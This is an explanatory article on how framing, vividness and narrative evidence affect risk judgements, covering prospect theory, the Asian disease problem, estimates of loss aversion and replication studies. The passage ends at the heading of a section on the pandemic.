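# How Framing and Vivid Stories Affect Judgements of Risk

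## What are framing, vividness and narrative effects?

A framing effect is a difference in judgement or choice that arises when people receive the same facts in different words. In the related vividness and narrative effects, people may react more strongly to concrete, easily pictured information, or to one individual's story, than to a bare statistic. Psychologists have often studied these effects on risks, where they can compare a stated probability with what people then choose or believe. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments in the early 1980s started the research on risky choices, treated framing as a challenge to the standard theory of rational choice.

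Suppose a vaccine causes an adverse event (an unwanted medical reaction) in 5% of the people who take it. A leaflet could state that 95% of recipients are unharmed or that 5% are harmed. It could also give the 5% figure and add either a description of the reaction, with its fever, shaking and two nights without sleep, or one patient's account of it.

"95% unharmed" and "5% harmed" are an example of equivalence framing, which describes identical outcomes in different words. A reader of either leaflet can work out the other figure by subtracting from 100. *The Effectiveness of Interventions for Increasing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, a systematic review, describes an online experiment in which people accepted less effective vaccines more readily after reading "95% safe" than "5% unsafe". Equivalent descriptions can also differ in scale, without one being positive and the other negative. Sahn,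 Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, cite a survey in which an education programme won more support at $250 a month than at $3,000 a year.

Emphasis framing draws attention to different aspects of an issue, so the descriptions do not carry the same information. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives the example of government aid to the poor, which a speaker can present as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. Someone can favour the aid under the first description and dislike it under the second without contradiction, because each gives a different reason to consider. Most framing research studies emphasis frames. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports that they made up about nine in ten of the frames in political communication experiments, so a general claim that "framing works"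 may rest on very little evidence about equivalent wordings. Brugman also counts "episodic" frames, which present an issue through a single case, as emphasis frames. The patient's story in the leaflet fits that description.

Vividness is a property of the information itself. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes the usual definition, which comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. By this definition, vivid information tends to catch attention and stir the imagination, and it does so more strongly the more it engages the emotions, the more "concrete and imagery-provoking" it is, and the closer it is to the person in the senses, in time or in space. Experimenters have varied these properties in quite different ways, so two experiments on "vividness" may have little in common. Some add a photograph to a text, some swap abstract words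 for concrete ones, and some replace a statistic with a personal story.

Narrative evidence is an account of one or a few cases, as opposed to a statistic about many. Freling et al. (2014) similarly distinguish a description of a specific instance from a numerical summary of a series of instances. Stories are usually vivid, but they need not be. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, point to experiments in which individual reports stated only that the event had happened, without any emotion, and still swayed people who had also seen the statistic. They call this excessive influence narrative bias. On their account, the formal error is a failure to weigh samples by their size, so that a few cases get more weight than they should relative to a summary of many.

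Only the two plain percentages, of the four leaflets, give the reader the same information. Brugman qualifies even this, because a writer's choice between them may hint at what the writer thinks of the vaccine. The vivid description keeps the rate at 5% but adds how bad the reaction is. The patient's story adds a single case, which is almost no evidence about the rate if the 5% comes from a large trial. It also adds some detail about what the reaction is like to live through. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, identifies that kind of detail as what stories can provide.

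### Expected utility and description invariance

Researchers usually use expected utility theory as the standard for judging whether a response to wording is inconsistent. An older and simpler idea is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible amount by its probability and adding up the products. A lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. Daniel Bernoulli used this ticket in 1738 to show that its worth to a buyer also depends on the buyer's wealth. A rich man has good reason to pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper does not, because the same amount of money matters more to the pauper.

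Expected utility therefore replaces the amount with a utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with the probabilities as weights. Take someone who rates coming through the vaccination unharmed at 100, suffering an adverse event at 40, and going without the vaccine at 80. (The numbers are invented.) For this person, accepting the vaccine has an expected utility of

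0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 95 + 2 = 97,

which beats 80. Both of the plain leaflets supply the same 0.95 and the same 0.05, so the answer cannot depend on which one the person read. The vivid description is a different matter. A reader who had not grasped how bad the reaction was may have good reason to lower the 40, although it would have to fall to −300 before going without the vaccine came out ahead. Nothing in the description gives a reason to change the 0.05.

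Description invariance is the requirement that the two leaflets lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman write that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". In their account, two descriptions belong to the same problem if the person choosing would agree on reflection that they do. They considered the principle so basic that theorists tend to assume it without stating it. When experiments contradicted other parts of the theory, some theorists kept invariance but gave up transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

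The demand for consistency is weak in one respect, because expected utility theory does not specify what utilities a person should have. Someone who dreads the reaction enough can refuse the vaccine without inconsistency. As Kühberger points out, a suitable utility function can accommodate either preference in a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. But no utility function can accommodate a person who accepts a vaccine when told that it leaves 95% unharmed and refuses the same vaccine when told that it harms 5%.

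Tversky and Kahneman's first illustration is a choice between two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and the period just after it, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation therapy, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Some respondents read these figures, and others read the matching numbers of deaths. In the survival version, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as it did patients. People would satisfy invariance, meaning that their choices would not depend on the description, if they first converted every description into one standard form, such as the survival rate. They do not do this spontaneously when making decisions, although Tversky and Kahneman note that vision does something like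 it, since a white circle still looks white and circular from a sharp angle in dim light.

### Three types of equivalence framing

Early studies of positive and negative wording seemed to contradict each other. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, attributed this to researchers using the word "framing" for different manipulations. They proposed a typology that later writers have widely adopted.

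Risky-choice framing affects a person's willingness to take a risk. The standard example is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. Both options are described either by how many of 600 people would be saved or by how many would die.

Attribute framing describes one characteristic of a single thing in either positive or negative terms, and people evaluate that thing rather than choose between gambles. For example, ground beef can be described as 80% lean or 20% fat, and a vaccine as leaving 95% of people unharmed or harming 5%. Changing only the wording is harder than it looks. Barnes and Colagiuri (2022), in *Positive Attribute Framing Increases COVID-19 Booster Vaccine Intention for Unfamiliar Vaccines*, took real leaflets for three COVID-19 vaccines and reworded the side-effect rates positively, so that a common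 side effect became one that 90 or more people in 100 may not get. They also added a graphic of the risk to the positive leaflets alone, so any difference between their groups could come from the graphic as well as the wording.

Goal framing, also called message framing, encourages an action by stating either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it, and this choice affects how persuasive the message is. Sahn and colleagues give an example of two equivalent statements: with this drug you will be protected from malaria, and without it you will be unprotected. They warn that many goal-framing experiments use statements that are not equivalent. In one, some participants read that keeping a pollution rule would create jobs, while others read that scrapping it would destroy jobs. These are separate predictions, and a person could believe one and doubt the other. Goal framing can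 therefore involve either equivalence or emphasis, so each study needs checking before it is counted as evidence against description invariance.

### What an experiment can measure

A leaflet might change whether people take the vaccine (their choice), how likely they think an adverse event is (judged probability), or how dangerous the vaccine seems to them (perceived risk). A change in one does not guarantee a change in the others.

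Betsch and colleagues measured judged probability and perceived risk separately in 277 students in Germany, who had read about a vaccine against an invented disease. For judged probability they asked, "What is the probability of experiencing adverse events if you get vaccinated?", and the students filled in a percentage. For perceived risk they asked, "How risky do you judge the vaccination to be?", and the students marked an unnumbered line from "not risky at all" to "very risky". Only the percentage has a right answer, or at least a statistic to compare it with. Even on the narrowest common definition, perceived risk includes the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood, and researchers have added dread, control and whether the person takes the risk voluntarily. In this experiment the individual stories changed perceived risk much more than they changed the percentages.

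Betsch and colleagues asked the students how likely they would be to get the vaccination if they could have it the following week, so they measured intentions rather than actual choices. Many studies do the same. Intentions are easier to measure than behaviour, but they may not match what people go on to do.

The name of a measure can obscure what it includes. Tan, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Effects of COVID-19 vaccine safety framing on parental reactions*, report a "risk perception" score that combines how severely side effects could harm the parent's children, how worried the parent would be and how likely an adverse event seemed. If wording raised worry without changing perceived likelihood, the combined score would still rise, and a reader could easily mistake this for a change in judged probability.

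### How large is an effect?

The plainest measure is a difference in percentage points. In the lung cancer study, support for radiation rose from 18% to 44%, a difference of 26 points. Points are not the same as per cent. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, a randomised trial, found that the words "very low risk" beside the number raised the share of people willing to take a hypothetical vaccine by 3.0 points from 65%, which is a relative increase of nearly 5%. (The label adds somebody's verdict on the number, so this is not equivalence framing.)

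Ratings need a different measure, because ten points on one scale may mean more than ten on another. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. If one leaflet produces danger ratings ten points higher than another, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, found an average d of 0.31 for the effect of vivid messages on attitudes. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the vivid group would then have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, against 50% if vividness had no effect.

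A correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities are related. Its square is the share of variation they have in common. Among the German students, the percentage estimates and danger ratings correlated at 0.61, so they shared a little over a third of their variation and were far from interchangeable. Some researchers also use r to express the difference between two groups. For small effects in groups of equal size, r is then about half of d.

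An effect's size and its statistical significance need separate attention. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and in a study with thousands of participants even a tiny difference can meet that test. Tan and colleagues told 3,861 Chinese parents either that a dose of vaccine had a more than 99.988% chance of causing no adverse event or that it had a less than 0.012% chance of causing one. The wording had almost no effect on risk perception (r = 0.006) or on the intention to vaccinate a child when the vaccine became available (r = 0.010). Parents who read the positive version gave vaccine safety a higher priority for government, and that difference was statistically significant, but it was still tiny (r = 0.050).

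Small studies have the opposite problem, which distorts averages through publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than null ones. Suppose the true effect of some wording is a d of 0.2, and many teams test it with 50 people in each of two groups. With groups that small, a result reaches the usual threshold of significance only if the observed d is about 0.4 or more. If journals publish those results and leave the rest unpublished, every published estimate in the expected direction is at least double the true effect, and pooling them does not correct the error. Blondé and Girandola did look for unpublished work, but they left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the means and standard deviations. They also lost 30 of 57 eligible articles because the full text or the necessary data were missing. Null results among the missing studies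 would have moved the 0.31 estimate towards zero, but the size of that change can't be estimated from the remaining studies.

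## How does prospect theory explain a change of choice when only the wording changes?

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. They kept expected utility theory as the standard for how people should choose. Both theories score an option by a weighted sum of the values of its outcomes, but prospect theory values outcomes as gains or losses instead of final states, and a 5% probability need not have a weight of 0.05. Two descriptions of the same option can therefore get different scores.

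### From the description to the choice

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, divide a decision into a framing phase and an evaluation phase. During framing, the person forms a picture of the options, their outcomes and the conditions those outcomes depend on. The picture includes a reference point, the state against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. Someone who expected a £1,000 bonus and receives £600 can treat it as a gain of £600 compared with last month's bank balance or as a loss of £400 compared with the balance they expected.

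During evaluation, the person attaches a subjective value v(x) to each gain or loss x, with the reference point itself valued at zero. Each probability p gets a decision weight w(p), which is its influence on the choice. The weight is 0 for an impossible event and 1 for a certain one, but it doesn't rise in a straight line between them. If an option yields x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise leaves things as they are, its overall value is

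w(p) × v(x) + w(q) × v(y),

and the person picks the option with the highest total. (A slightly different formula applies when every possible outcome is a gain, or every one a loss.) Tversky and Kahneman point out that if v and w were both straight lines, the ranking of the options would not depend on the framing at all. Their explanation of framing effects therefore rests on the shapes of the two curves.

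In prospect theory, the value curve is S-shaped and flattens out in both directions away from the reference point. The difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and winning $120, and the same goes for losses. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, so a loss carries more weight than a gain of the same size. This is called loss aversion, and it would explain why people turn down an even bet on a coin toss. The theory also includes a weighting curve, which gives low probabilities more weight than their stated value and moderate or high probabilities less.

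### The certainty effect and the reflection effect

Cutting the probability of a prize by a given factor matters more to people if the prize was certain to begin with. This is called the certainty effect, and the shape of the weighting curve explains it. Tversky and Kahneman gave 77 people a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and 78% chose the sure $30. They gave another 81 people a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 58% chose the $45 option. One participant in ten played for real money. The second choice has the same prizes as the first, with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility theory a person who prefers the $30 option in one should prefer it in the other.

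Another 85 people chose between the same 25% chance of $30 and 20% chance of $45, described as a two-stage game. The game had a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose between these before the game began. In this version 74% chose the $30, compared with 42% when the problem stated the overall probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect. People ignored the stage common to both options and treated the $30 as certain, although they had only a one-in-four chance of getting it. The description changed their choices by affecting how they treated the probabilities, without switching between gains and losses.

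The reflection effect is a reversal of preference when gains become losses. In the 1979 paper, 80% of 95 respondents preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a family at the time, to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. With losses of the same amounts, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. Both times, the majority chose the option with the worse average outcome, taking a sure gain of 3,000 over an expected gain of 3,200 and an expected loss of 3,200 over a sure loss of 3,000. A general dislike of uncertainty can't explain this, because most people chose the uncertain option when they faced a loss.

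### The formulas of 1992

Kahneman and Tversky had at first described the two curves without giving equations for them. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied the equations as part of a revision called cumulative prospect theory. The revision changed how the theory weights options with several outcomes, but not the calculation for a gamble with one prize or one loss. The value of a gain or loss is

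v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x,

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x.

An exponent of 1 would make the curve straight, so 0.88 is a mild bend. The 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient. The decision weight is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. (The paper uses δ for the losses.) At γ = 1 the weight would equal the probability. For a few probabilities the formula gives these weights:

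| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 33.3% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 66.7% | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.85 |

All four parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Stanford and Berkeley, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. They received $25 regardless of their choices. The typical student valued a 50% chance of $100 at only $36, but a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff. The pattern reversed for losses. A 50% chance of losing $100 seemed only as bad as losing $42 for certain, while a 5% chance seemed as bad as losing $8. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. Tversky and Kahneman found that the weighting formula fitted well between 5% and 95%, but warned that outside that range people may greatly overweight a very small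 probability or ignore it altogether.

The formulas reproduce the certainty effect. A sure $30 scores 19.9 and an 80% chance of $45 scores 17.3, so the formulas predict that people will choose the sure $30. Dividing both probabilities by four leaves a 25% chance of $30, which scores 5.8, and a 20% chance of $45, which scores 7.4, so the predicted choice changes to the $45 gamble.

### The disease problem

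In the best-known framing experiment, from the 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes, assuming that the scientific estimates of the consequences were exact. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
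|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people are saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are: chosen by 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people die: chosen by 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: chosen by 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the certain programme is the same in both rows, and so is the gamble. Support for the certain programme still fell by 50 percentage points. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have switched from the certain programme to the gamble if they had read the other wording.

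In prospect theory, the wording changes the choice by shifting the reference point. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 people are dead, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which all 600 are alive, so every death is a loss. Kühberger calls this the leading explanation of risky-choice framing and remarks that lives can only be lost in the story itself, so the gains exist only in the description.

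With the 1992 parameters, the lives-saved version works out as follows:

certain programme: 200^0.88 ≈ 106

gamble: 0.336 × 600^0.88 ≈ 0.336 × 278 ≈ 94

The certain programme has the higher value. For the deaths, leaving aside the multiplier of 2.25 for the moment, the losses are:

certain programme: 400^0.88 ≈ 195

gamble: 0.564 × 600^0.88 ≈ 0.564 × 278 ≈ 157

A smaller loss is better, so people now prefer the gamble. Multiplying both figures by 2.25 gives 439 and 353, which leaves their order unchanged. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, state the general rule that the loss aversion coefficient cancels out of any choice in which all the outcomes are losses. Even a person who gave losses only half the weight of gains would make the same choice.

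Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 explanation of the reversal relied on the bend in the value curve and the underweighting of moderate and high probabilities. Loss aversion is easily mistaken for the cause. Kühberger's definition of loss aversion, for example, includes "making riskier decisions when faced with losses", which the theory attributes to those two features.

In the lives-saved version, the preference for certainty comes from the bend in the value curve. The first 200 lives are worth 106, and the other 400 add only 172, or 86 for each further 200. Probability weighting has almost no effect here, because a probability of one third gets a weight of almost exactly one third. With a straight value curve, the certain option would score 200 and the gamble about 202. In the version with deaths, the bend alone would give the gamble only a slight advantage, with a loss of 186 against 195 for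 the certain option. Most of the gap arises because a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths gets a weight of only 0.56, while the certain deaths count in full.

This calculation applies parameters from small money gambles to hundreds of human lives, so I would not read much into the exact scores. We also can't use them to predict that 72% of people, rather than 60% or 90%, will choose the certain programme. Tversky and Kahneman themselves said that some people do not fit the curves. The formula also sets the value of saving nobody at zero, so the two-thirds chance of saving no one adds nothing to the gamble's score. Kühberger cites evidence that a value of zero is unrealistic.

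With these parameters, prospect theory also predicts that the reversal occurs only over a middle range of probabilities. If the choice is between saving 30 people for certain and a 5% chance of saving all 600, the gamble is better under both wordings. It has a value of 37 against 20 when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and a loss of 237 against 266 when they are described as deaths. If the choice is between saving 570 people for certain and a 95% chance of saving all 600, the certain programme is better under both wordings.

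The same curves can lead people to make choices that are hard to defend, whatever their attitude to risk. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to consider together. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these two choices, which 73% of people made, give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. The researchers showed these combined options to 86 other people, and all of them chose the better one.

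### Where the reference point comes from

Prospect theory takes the reference point as an input. Once people treat the survivors as gains or the deaths as losses, the theory's value curves predict the reversal, but it has no equation for how the wording sets the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman admitted this in 1992, writing that "no formal theory of framing is available". A researcher who can choose the reference point after seeing the data can make the theory fit many different results. Economists have tried to prevent this by tying the reference point to something measurable, such as what a person expected to receive.

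Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, tested this idea with 500 participants who chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row. Otherwise they would get either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. In one condition the $20 had a 45% chance and nothing had a 5% chance, and in the other these were swapped. The reward for an extra row was the same in both conditions, so the swap should not affect people who measure their earnings from what they already have. But if people measure their earnings against what they expect, a likely $20 raises the reference point, and a loss-averse person should work more to avoid falling short of it.

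The effect of the swap was larger among people who had been identified earlier as more loss-averse, as the expectations account predicts. The overall pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 1,024 people could exchange one item for another. The account also predicts that people who give gains more weight than losses will respond in the opposite direction, and they did so in one of the two experiments but not the other. Expectations therefore seem to be part of the answer, at least for earnings and exchanges. Neither experiment varied the wording of a fixed set of outcomes, so it remains an assumption, though a natural one, that the word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths.

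### How large is loss aversion?

Loss aversion cancels out of the disease problem, but it matters whenever an option mixes possible gains with possible losses. Researchers have also used it to explain why a message about what people lose by not acting might persuade them more than one about what they gain by acting. Many still cite 2.25, the median for those 25 graduate students. Brown and colleagues note that Tversky and Kahneman reported no measure of how much the students differed.

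*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the 2021 working paper, gives a much broader estimate, pooling 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean coefficient was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. On average, a loss counts for about twice as much as an equal gain. The raw estimates in the working paper have a long upper tail, with a median of only 1.69.

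Other methods give lower estimates of loss aversion. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier reanalysis by Walasek and colleagues, who fitted one version of prospect theory to the raw choices behind 19 estimates and got an average coefficient of 1.31. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports a test that separates loss aversion from the bend in the value curve and from probability weighting. The coefficient was between 1.25 and 1.45 and changed little with the size of the stakes. Some of the larger estimates may therefore include effects that belong to other parts of the theory.

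The main dispute is about how many people are loss-averse. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Although the bet loses money on average, 60% accepted it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. A group of 87 experts, most of whom expected the two populations to be alike, had predicted 31% for the students and 30% for the general public. The public did not simply enjoy gambling, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, although the gamble was worth $7.50 on average.

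To separate attitudes to losses from general attitudes to risk, Chapman and colleagues then used a procedure that chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. In three measurements in representative samples, 57%, 47% and 55% of people were loss-tolerant, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains. In the student samples, 32%, 22% and 16% were loss-tolerant. Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a recent financial shock, which suggests that the measure reflects more than careless answers.

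These results conflict less with the average of about 2 than they seem to. About half of the studies behind that average used university populations, in which loss aversion is more common. Chapman and colleagues add that many earlier experiments offered few or no bets with a negative average payoff, and people can't show much loss tolerance without such bets. I think the average summarizes the published experiments reasonably well but poorly predicts what a randomly chosen adult will do.

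Work from 2026 supports the view that people differ widely in loss aversion. Campos-Mercade and colleagues classified about a quarter of the participants in each of their experiments as gain-seeking. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion* (2026) reports interviews with business owners and managers in a competitive industry, of whom 74% had a loss-aversion coefficient above 1 and 30% had one above 3. Loss aversion rose with experience of the market, so it is not just a beginner's error that practice removes. The same study found that loss aversion in a retail chain's staffing decisions grew on slow days with smaller management teams and vanished on busy days, which suggests that the coefficient is not a fixed trait.

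Researchers also disagree about whether loss aversion and probability weighting are attitudes to risk at all. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25 for certain, so its correct value is $2.50. People misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, and those who made larger errors on one tended to do so on the other. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes comes from mistakes in valuing complicated options.

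Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and traced the similarity to the 75% of participants who had got comprehension questions wrong. Those participants valued a plainly better option below a worse one five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea replied that the critics had overestimated the confusion and relied too heavily on medians. He found that, in the full distribution of answers, even the participants the critics trusted tended to err in the direction of prospect theory. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts the findings but reads them as support for probability weighting and loss aversion, and treats complexity as one cause of both.

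Prospect theory predicts the same choices in the disease problem whatever the reason a two-thirds chance counts as 0.56. But if the reason is that people handle probabilities badly, then much of the preference for the gamble in the version with deaths is a miscalculation, which would be harder to defend as a considered attitude to risk.

### Stated probabilities and estimated ones

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman limited their formal treatment to problems that give the probabilities as numbers. They expected decision weights to keep their main properties when people judge the probabilities themselves, but they also expected vagueness to affect the weights. Prospect theory does not cover how people make those judgements.

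Overweighting a probability is different from overestimating it. In the vaccine example, a reader may give the 5% chance of an adverse event a weight of 0.11 and still answer "5%" when a researcher asks how likely the event is. If a patient's story leads the same reader to put the chance at 15%, the weight rises to about 0.22, and the theory correctly implies that the vaccine becomes less attractive. But neither curve explains why the story changed the estimate, or predicts whether it would. The story might instead leave the estimate at 5% but make the reaction seem worse, or arouse enough fear to change the weight the reader gives to a 5% chance.

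## Which framing effects have been replicated?

The disease problem still produces a framing effect in almost every large replication, though the effect is a little over half its original size. The evidence for gain and loss framing in persuasive messages is much weaker, and the evidence for most other kinds of framing falls somewhere in between.

### The money choices of 1979

The broadest test of the evidence behind prospect theory used choices about money. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) updated the currencies and amounts in 17 of the hypothetical choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper and put them to 4,098 people in 19 countries. In the original study, between 64 and 141 people had answered each question.

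A question generally counted as replicated if people favoured the same option as in 1979 by more than chance would explain, and 94% of the questions did. Some effects, such as the certainty effect, appear only when researchers compare the answers to two questions. Of 13 such comparisons, 12 replicated. The exception was a test of the reflection effect in which people had no clear preference among either the gains or the losses, so no preference could reverse. The reflection effect was also the least consistent across countries. It appeared in 73% of the tests, while the other five effects from the 1979 paper appeared in all 19 countries.

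Of the effects measured in individual countries, 77% were smaller than the originals. Ruggeri and colleagues still conclude that the foundations of prospect theory "replicate beyond any reasonable thresholds". That is fair as a description of how people choose, but the results are less decisive about the theory itself. Prospect theory could accommodate 91% of the choices, but any choice that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. The 47% of choices that fitted prospect theory alone are therefore more informative.

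None of the 17 questions was the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published two years later.

### The disease problem

In a project known as Many Labs, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*) gave the same computerised tests of 13 psychological effects to 36 separate samples, totalling 6,344 people. One test was the disease problem, with the participants' own country in place of the United States. They specified their main analyses before collecting data and pooled the results from every site, so publication bias could not inflate the average.

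The pooled effect was a d of 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original experiment. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples, and no sample had a significant effect in the opposite direction. Many samples had only about 100 people, so a few non-significant results are unsurprising even if the true effect is the same everywhere. The results varied no more between samples than chance would produce. The effect did not differ detectably between online and laboratory participants, or between participants in the United States and elsewhere. Other effects in the project replicated much less well with the same participants. Earlier research had suggested that seeing an American flag makes Americans' political answers more conservative, but here the pooled d was 0.03.

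Meta-analyses give similar figures. Kühberger reports that his 1998 meta-analysis covered about 30,000 participants and found an average d of 0.31 across many kinds of framing task. Steiger and Kühberger extended it 20 years later, corrected for publication bias and got 0.52. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, and Kühberger takes the increase as a sign that publication bias is not a problem in this field. Researchers still argue about the correction methods, so the Many Labs result is better evidence on whether publication bias is a problem. Steiger and Kühberger also found that the effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on how researchers had designed the task.

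An effect of 0.60 is still large enough to matter. Kühberger equates it to a rise in support for an option from 36% to 64%. An older meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that closely followed the disease problem found a somewhat smaller gap. On average, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss. The difference was 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original experiment.

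Researchers sometimes mean different things by a successful replication. Prospect theory predicts that most people will choose the certain option when the outcomes are framed as gains and the gamble when they are framed as losses, but many studies test only whether the two groups differ. Kühberger gives an invented example in which 10 of 30 people choose the certain gain and 3 of 30 choose the certain loss. The groups differ significantly, but most people in both prefer the gamble. The averages of 63% and 41% do fall on opposite sides of 50%, although only just.

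Even in the original experiment, about a quarter of each group chose the option prospect theory does not predict. Researchers have looked for traits that distinguish people who respond to framing from those who do not, but have found little. Kühberger reports no consistent link with thinking style, only small effects of skill with numbers, and at most a small effect of age.

### Changing the numbers and the descriptions

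Most replications keep the 600 lives and the probabilities of one third and two thirds, so the effect could depend on those details. DeKay and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, tested this by replacing one experiment with a great many tiny ones, each with a different combination of features. According to Kühberger, the first set of these experiments used human lives, animal lives, money and crops, in quantities from a tenth of the usual figure to ten times that figure. It also used 13 probabilities and varied the order and layout of the options. The framing effect persisted across nearly all of these changes and averaged about 26 percentage points.

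The effect was smaller when the probabilities were extreme, such as 1% or 99%, than when they were moderate. This agrees in part with the 1992 version of prospect theory, which predicts a preference reversal only over a middle range of probabilities. But the theory also predicts that at low probabilities people will gamble for gains and avoid gambles with losses, the opposite of the usual pattern. Kühberger reports that the meta-analysis of disease-like problems found no such switch.

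Another result from DeKay and colleagues is harder to explain with prospect theory. When they replaced the certain option with a slightly risky one, the framing effect became up to twice as large, although the theory predicts that it should shrink. In prospect theory, certain outcomes get extra weight, which makes a certain gain more attractive and a certain loss less attractive. Making the certain option slightly risky removes much of that extra weight, so the wording should matter less. The result doesn't cast doubt on the framing effect itself, but it suggests that prospect theory's account of it is at least incomplete.

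The original descriptions also differed in what they left out. In the lives-saved version, the description of the certain programme mentions only the 200 people who are saved, while that of the gamble mentions both the chance that everyone is saved and the chance that nobody is. In the version with deaths, the description of the certain programme mentions only the 400 who die. In 2001, the political scientist James Druckman found that the preference for one option over the other disappears when the certain programme is described as saving 200 people and letting 400 die. Results like this led some researchers to suspect that framing effects arise only when the descriptions are incomplete in different ways.

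DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants whose descriptions mentioned the good outcomes, the bad outcomes or both, using samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual framing effect could grow, vanish or reverse depending on what the descriptions included. Mismatched descriptions account for only part of the effect, though. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the work with 1,697 people whose characteristics closely matched US census figures. Of these, 477 chose between completely described options, and an effect remained. Gain or loss wording can therefore influence choices even when every outcome is stated, but the size of the standard effect partly reflects what the standard descriptions omit.

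### The pandemic as a test

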